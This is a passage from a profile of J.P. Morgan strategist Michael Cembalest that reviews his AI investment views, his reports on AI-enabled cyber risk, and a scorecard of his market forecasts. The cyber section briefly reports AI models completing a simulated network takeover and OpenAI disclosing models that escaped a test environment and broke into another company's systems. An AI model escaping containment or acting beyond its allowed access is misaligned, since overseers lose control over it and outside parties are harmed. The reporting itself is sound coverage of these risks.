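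He was more concerned that so many other companies had come to depend on the spending. The share of companies expecting higher earnings usually follows a survey of manufacturers, but since the AI boom began it has risen well above the level expected from the survey. He took this as a sign that hyperscaler money was reaching the rest of the market. If so, a cut in spending could hurt suppliers' profits long before anyone knew what the data centers would earn.

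J.P. Morgan's Strategic Investment Advisory Group, which Cembalest chairs, gave investors more upbeat advice in *AI-conscious asset allocation*. In the report, Cembalest, Gross and colleagues recommend that investors "lean into core AI technology", spread their AI exposure across different kinds of assets, and rethink old assumptions about diversification. They acknowledge the danger by studying past investment booms, but they mainly explain how to own AI investments, whereas in the Outlook Cembalest asked whether the spending behind them would pay off.

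The group's report has twenty contributors from across the asset management business and a foreword by its chief executive that stresses the value of active management, which the business sells. Cembalest's newsletter is a better guide to his own views.

### Cyber risk and the frontier labs

In April 2026, Cembalest got an email from "Mary", presumably Mary Callahan Erdoes, who runs Asset & Wealth Management, telling him to look into Mythos. Mythos was a new Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but Cembalest (2026) admitted in the *Patchmageddon* podcast that he had thought it had something to do with the new *Odyssey* film.

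Cembalest was spooked by a chart showing how AI models performed in a simulated attack on a company network. The UK's AI Security Institute had built the simulation, which had 32 steps, from first scouting to full control. Earlier models got about halfway at best, but Mythos completed it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did the same, and Cembalest (2026) compared the two models in May in *Abandon ship!*

On July 22, he published a full report with help from the bank's security staff. *Patchmageddon* (Cembalest, 2026) argues that AI finds flaws faster than organizations can fix them. Researchers disclosed about 48,000 software vulnerabilities in 2025, and developers patched about 7,500. Companies are also slow to install available patches, and a fix already existed in about 60% of breaches. Pat Opet, the bank's head of information security, explained on the podcast that every patch needs testing because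 it can break something else. Much of the code belongs to open-source projects, many of which depend on a few unpaid volunteers.

Cembalest cited a dashboard called the Zero Day Clock, on which the median time from disclosure of a software flaw to the first attack fell from about a year in 2021 to a day in 2026. Part of that fall may be due to incomplete data, because a flaw disclosed in the spring of 2026 can appear in a July count only if someone has already exploited it. The newest data therefore omit slower attacks. Attackers use only 1.5% to 2% of disclosed flaws in a given year.

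His overall warning doesn't depend on the dashboard. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, concludes that the new models help both attackers and defenders but that the costs may favor attackers. Cembalest also stressed that software developers can use the same models to repair their code.

Open-weight models are the hardest part of the problem. Anyone can download their trained parameters and run them, users can strip the safeguards in minutes, and the developer can't recall a downloaded model. The bank's security staff had expected China to need 9 to 12 months to produce an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, and Anthropic expected other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. Yet Cembalest reported in July that the bank had already found the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a new Chinese model,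 to be on par with those of the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Even so, he was suspicious of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. The day before the report came out, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped its test environment and broken into another company's systems. Cembalest wrote that it "would be ironic" if American labs wanted to ban Chinese open-weight models on security grounds when their own models posed such risks.

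By September 10, he no longer framed his view as conditional. In *Libertarians at the Gate*, Cembalest (2026) described 72 "remarkable and disturbing" hours in AI, with large jumps in capability and new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic about models escaping their limits. He accused the labs of a "relentless campaign" for "regulatory moats" to weaken competition from American and Chinese open models.

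The labs do have a commercial motive to favor restrictions on open models, which would protect their prices just as they were preparing to sell shares to the public. In July Cembalest had shown that new models from Meta, SpaceXAI and China performed nearly as well as the best from OpenAI and Anthropic for a third to a tenth of the cost. Finance chiefs had told him they were thinking about switching to cheaper models for some tasks.

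The blogger pastormiles, in *What Dario Wanted*, describes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on safety grounds for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and for government power to block unsafe releases. Critics see this as bureaucracy, and the investor David Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driver's licenses. Amodei defended his approach in a rare post on X in August. Kahn (2026) countered in the *Fortune* article *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

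Cembalest's July report supports much of Amodei's argument. If users can remove the safeguards from a powerful model in minutes, testing it before release is the last chance to stop it. Such rules would also bind Anthropic, and government controls have already hurt the company. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Washington put export controls on Mythos and its more restricted version, Fable, after someone found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality, according to Cembalest, and later restored Fable.

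The charge of moat-building is stronger against a ban on Chinese open models, which would remove competitors without making American models safer, than against a testing rule that applies to every developer. Rich labs could still afford the testing more easily than small ones.

He continued to cover AI through the fall. In October, after a week of meetings in California, he wrote "Califoreboding" about what was worrying his clients there. According to J.P. Morgan's summary, they asked about Anthropic's "dire warnings" on open-weight models and about how much of the market's growth came from AI. After Democrats won heavily in the November midterm elections, he discussed the vote as an "implicit midterm referendum on AI", in the words of the podcast's episode notes. Ten days later he published "The Icarus Files", an issue on Nvidia. Of the ten companies that have ever been the largest in the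 S&P 500, Nvidia got there fastest.

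## His forecasts checked against outcomes

In *Rear Window*, his issue of September 1, 2026, Cembalest graded the market calls he had made between August 2025 and July 2026. He listed nine as right and six as ones he "got wrong" or "missed". Three of those six were failed calls and the other three were rallies he never wrote about, so he was right on nine of twelve calls, or 75%. He left one more call undecided, his January advice to hold less in American stocks relative to the rest of the world, because the two had returned about the same.

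Nobody outside J.P. Morgan seems to have published a tally of his forecasts, so his own tally is the best starting point. These are the main calls, with results through August 31, 2026.

| Date | Call | Yardstick | Result | His grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 12, 2025 | Healthcare stocks are good value | Returns against technology and the S&P 500 | Matched technology, beat the S&P 500 | Right |
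| Sept 24, 2025 | Oracle's shares and debt are overpriced | Share price and cost of default insurance | Shares fell sharply, insurance cost soared | Right |
| Jan 1, 2026 | Hyperscalers will stop outperforming | Returns against the market | Lagged the S&P 500, with or without technology | Right |
| Mar 3, 2026 | The revival of nuclear power is an illusion so far | Nuclear stocks against other energy stocks | Lagged renewables and oil and gas | Right |
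| Mar 17, 2026 | Investors have oversold software stocks | Share prices | Up 20% to 30% | Right |
| June 23, 2026 | Korean and chip stocks are dangerously high | Share prices | Began falling almost at once | Right |
| Sept 24, 2025 | Chicago and Illinois risk long-term insolvency | Cost of default insurance | Fell | Wrong |
| Oct 16, 2025 | Western suppliers of critical minerals are attractive | Share index | Flat | Wrong |
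| May 26, 2026 | 32 Chinese AI stocks are attractive | Returns against 42 American AI stocks | Fell, and lagged the American group | Wrong |

### The market calls

Cembalest's clearest success was his call on Oracle. The company's debt was already 500% of shareholders' equity, compared with 50% at Amazon, and it needed to borrow more to build what it had promised OpenAI. Cembalest said its shares and debt were overpriced, and both then lost value. On the podcast, he said the yearly cost of insuring the debt against default had risen from between 0.3% and 0.5% of the amount insured to more than 2%.

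The healthcare call was also largely right. The sector was trading near its lowest valuation ever relative to the market, and every part of it except equipment makers recovered over the next year. Cembalest admits to some luck. He says Warren Buffett invested in the insurer UnitedHealth on the day the issue came out.

He is proud of the software call because he made it during a panic. A memo from Citrini Research had convinced many investors that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, would ruin traditional software companies. Daily trading in a software fund reached about 60% of its total value, a level last seen in 2002 and 2003, although forecasts of the companies' earnings had barely moved. The rebound is good evidence that investors had sold too much, but five months of share prices can't show whether agents will eventually take the companies' customers.

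Hyperscaler shares returned about three times as much as the S&P 500 from 2022 to 2025. In the Outlook, Cembalest warned that weaker cash flow and heavier borrowing could end that run. He was right about the shares, which lagged in the first eight months of 2026. But the companies' cloud revenue grew fast over the same period, so his question about the return on data centers was still open.

His timing on Korea was almost perfect. He says he published his warning on the day the market peaked, though he doesn't claim to have fully planned it. He was worried about borrowing, including record loans to Korean investors buying shares and heavy use of funds that multiply the daily moves of chip stocks. Even after the fall, Korea and Taiwan were up a great deal for the year. He had not foreseen those gains in the Outlook, so an investor who relied on him alone would have had few Korean shares to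 sell in June.

Japan, smaller American companies, and Asian and emerging market bonds also did well, though he hadn't recommended them. Several kinds of those bonds returned 4% to 7% while US Treasuries and high grade corporate bonds were flat. He deserves credit for listing these omissions, but there is no consistent way to count the rallies a strategist leaves out of his forecasts.

His two failed stock recommendations were Western mineral suppliers, which had already made most of their gains, and Chinese AI stocks, which had also done well before he wrote about them. Healthcare and software, the two sectors he was right to recommend, had just performed very badly. Four calls are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest he is better at recognizing when investors are too pessimistic than at picking investments that are already popular.

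### Yardsticks that don't fit

Cembalest's case against small modular reactors is about what they will cost to build and run. Nuclear stocks can lag for many other reasons, and he measured their performance from March 3, just after the Iran war began, when oil and gas companies were about to benefit from higher prices. Six months of share prices are almost no evidence of what reactors that nobody has finished will cost. His cost argument may well be right, but it's too early to judge.

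He made the same mistake in judging his own forecast about Chicago and Illinois. He had warned of long-term insolvency, citing a 16.7% rise in Chicago's residential property taxes and pension promises that the state constitution makes very hard to cut. A year later default insurance on both had become cheaper, which he called a pie in the face. But cheaper insurance doesn't prove that a city can pay its pensions 20 years from now, so this forecast also needs more time. He was clearly right about municipal debt in 2011, when he disputed predictions of a wave of defaults that never came.

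The evidence for his November 2025 warning about traditional media companies is mixed. Shares of Fox and Paramount fell, while Disney and Comcast were flat in a market that rose 14%. But he also counts Netflix's fall as evidence, even though Netflix is one of the streaming companies taking viewers from traditional television and he says he doesn't understand why its shares fell. Viewing figures are better evidence for his warning, as broadcast and cable television's share of American viewing fell from 51% to 40% in about two years.

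Cembalest advised against betting on a fall in the dollar. The currency drifted up slightly in 2026 and, after the Treasury intervened in the bond market in August, was still flat for the year, so anyone who bet on a fall gained nothing.

### The Federal Reserve call

Cembalest's most doubtful grade for himself is on interest rates. He says that on September 2, 2025 he believed the Fed's next move would be a hike. He marks this as right, but the Fed's next move was a cut, fifteen days later.

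Cembalest was more cautious in the original issue than in his summary of it. In *Fair Shakes*, Cembalest (2025) asked whether the Fed was really going to cut rates with core inflation (which leaves out food and energy) at 3%. He showed that it had rarely cut rates while businesses were reporting rising prices, with 1989 to 1991 the main exception. He still concluded that the Fed "will probably also ease once or twice", although his evidence sounds like an argument for a hike, or at least for no cut. He didn't forecast a hike anywhere in the thirteen pages on the economy.

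On September 17 the Federal Reserve (2025) lowered its target range by a quarter of a percentage point to 4% to 4.25%, citing greater risks to employment. The Federal Reserve's *FOMC Statement* (2025) page lists two more cuts, on October 29 and December 10, which took the range to 3.5% to 3.75%. The Federal Reserve (2026) kept it there on July 29, 2026. When Cembalest graded his call, the Fed had cut rates three times and had not raised them.

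He used a different measure, the price of futures contracts that let traders bet on the Fed's rate in December 2026. By September 2026 the contracts implied a rate of about 3.8%, almost a point higher than a year earlier, so traders in September 2025 had expected roughly 2.9%. The Fed's range was then 4.25% to 4.5%, which means they were betting on about six quarter-point cuts.

The futures therefore show that traders expected too many cuts, not that the next move would be a hike. The call was wrong as Cembalest states it in *Rear Window*. He would have a stronger claim if he graded what he actually wrote, because "once or twice" was much closer to the three cuts of 2025 than the six that traders expected.

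The Fed did raise rates two weeks after Cembalest published his grades. Irwin (2026), in *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*, noted that the hike could put Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, at odds with President Trump. The vote was 12–0 and the hike was the first in three years, according to Rogers (2026), in *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision*. Cembalest deserves some credit here, since *Rear Window* included charts showing that hiring, prices and delivery times looked more like past periods of rising rates than of falling ones. On October 28 the Fed held the range at 3.75% to 4%, but two officials wanted another hike, as Gioino (2026) reported in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*. Cembalest's 2025 call was still wrong, because the Fed cut rates three times before it raised them.

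### Choosing what to grade

If we mark the Fed call wrong and leave out nuclear power and Chicago because it is too early to judge them, Cembalest got seven forecasts right and three wrong, or 70%. That is close to the 75% he gave himself, so generous marking isn't the main problem with the scorecard.

He also decided which calls to include, which is a bigger problem. The thirteen he considered, counting the undecided one, come from ten issues. *Fair Shakes* alone contains at least three other predictions that he didn't grade. He guessed that the Supreme Court would reinstate the tariffs Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law, but the Court ruled against them in February 2026. He expected growth to slow to about 1% in the second half of 2025, but the economy grew at an annual rate of more than 4% in the third quarter. He also expected the country to narrowly avoid a recession in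 2025 and 2026, and by July 2026 the Fed was describing growth as solid.

*Rear Window* covers only views on "sectors, rates and currencies", so he had a reason to leave these forecasts out. One of them also looked like a success by the summer. Still, the scorecard alone makes his forecasting that year look better than it was.

His successful forecasts also overlap. His warnings about Oracle, the hyperscalers and chip stocks all reflected the view that investors had become too excited about AI spending, so all three could have been wrong if that enthusiasm had continued. They are weaker evidence of skill than three correct forecasts on unrelated subjects would be.

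He measured the results as of August 31, when the oldest call was barely a year old and the newest about ten weeks old. The market then fell in the autumn, and Nvidia rebounded on November 23. Grades that depend on how AI stocks have done against other stocks can change within weeks, so the August results for hyperscalers, chips, software and Chinese AI companies shouldn't be treated as final. He also attached no probabilities to his calls, so readers can't check whether he is right more often when he is more confident.

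### Ten surprises for 2024

Cembalest's most famous forecast was that Joe Biden could leave the 2024 presidential race. It came from a list of ten surprises in the Outlook of January 1, 2024. He wrote the list as a one-time tribute to Byron Wien, a Wall Street strategist who had published one like it for decades. In J.P. Morgan's podcast *Top Ten Surprises for 2024* (2024), Cembalest said Biden could withdraw between Super Tuesday, in March, and the November election. Biden withdrew on July 21.

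The rest of the list did less well.

| Surprise | What happened in 2024 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The dollar stays within about 7% of its starting value and keeps its global role | Rose about 7% against major currencies and kept its role | Right, barely |
| The government wins one big antitrust case | A judge ruled in August that Google had an illegal search monopoly | Right |
| Biden leaves the race | He withdrew in July | Right |
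| A backlash hits driverless cars | Waymo opened its service to more of the public | Wrong |
| Leveraged loans lose much more than private credit in the next recession | No recession | Untested |
| Argentina's adoption of the dollar fails, if it tries | It didn't try | Untested |
| The war in Ukraine continues, with some American aid | No ceasefire, and Congress approved aid in April | Right |
| Regional bank stocks do well | Rose, but by less than the S&P 500 | Right |
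| Major cities lose power or gas because supply is short | Houston had huge outages, but storms caused them | Wrong |
| An inhaled COVID vaccine wins approval | American regulators approved none | Wrong |

Five forecasts were right, three were wrong and two were untested. Counting the Ukraine forecast as right is slightly generous, because Cembalest (2024), in *2024 Outlook*, expected Democrats to secure the aid by agreeing to spend more on border security. That bargain collapsed, and Congress passed the aid without it.

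Several of the eight forecasts were close to what most people already expected, such as a continuing war and a dominant dollar, so getting five right is less impressive than if all the events had seemed unlikely. Cembalest called the Argentine forecast "not a very bold prediction", and it could fail only if Argentina first took a step he thought it would struggle to take.

The Biden forecast was bolder and included a time window. His team had compared every pair of presidential candidates since 1790 and found that Biden and Trump were the second-oldest pair, even after adjusting for shorter lifespans in the past. He thought health might force one or both of them out, and that Biden might leave for other reasons. UBS's *President Biden withdraws from the race* describes how Biden left after a poor debate and weeks of pressure from senior Democrats and donors. Age was behind much of that pressure,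 so Cembalest had identified the right weakness, although illness didn't end the campaign.

On the podcast, Cembalest said that such lists are about what could happen, not what will. By that standard, the three misses don't count against him, but the Biden forecast can't count for much either. In the written Outlook, however, he repeatedly used the word "will", including for the city outages and the vaccine, so it is fair to score them as predictions.
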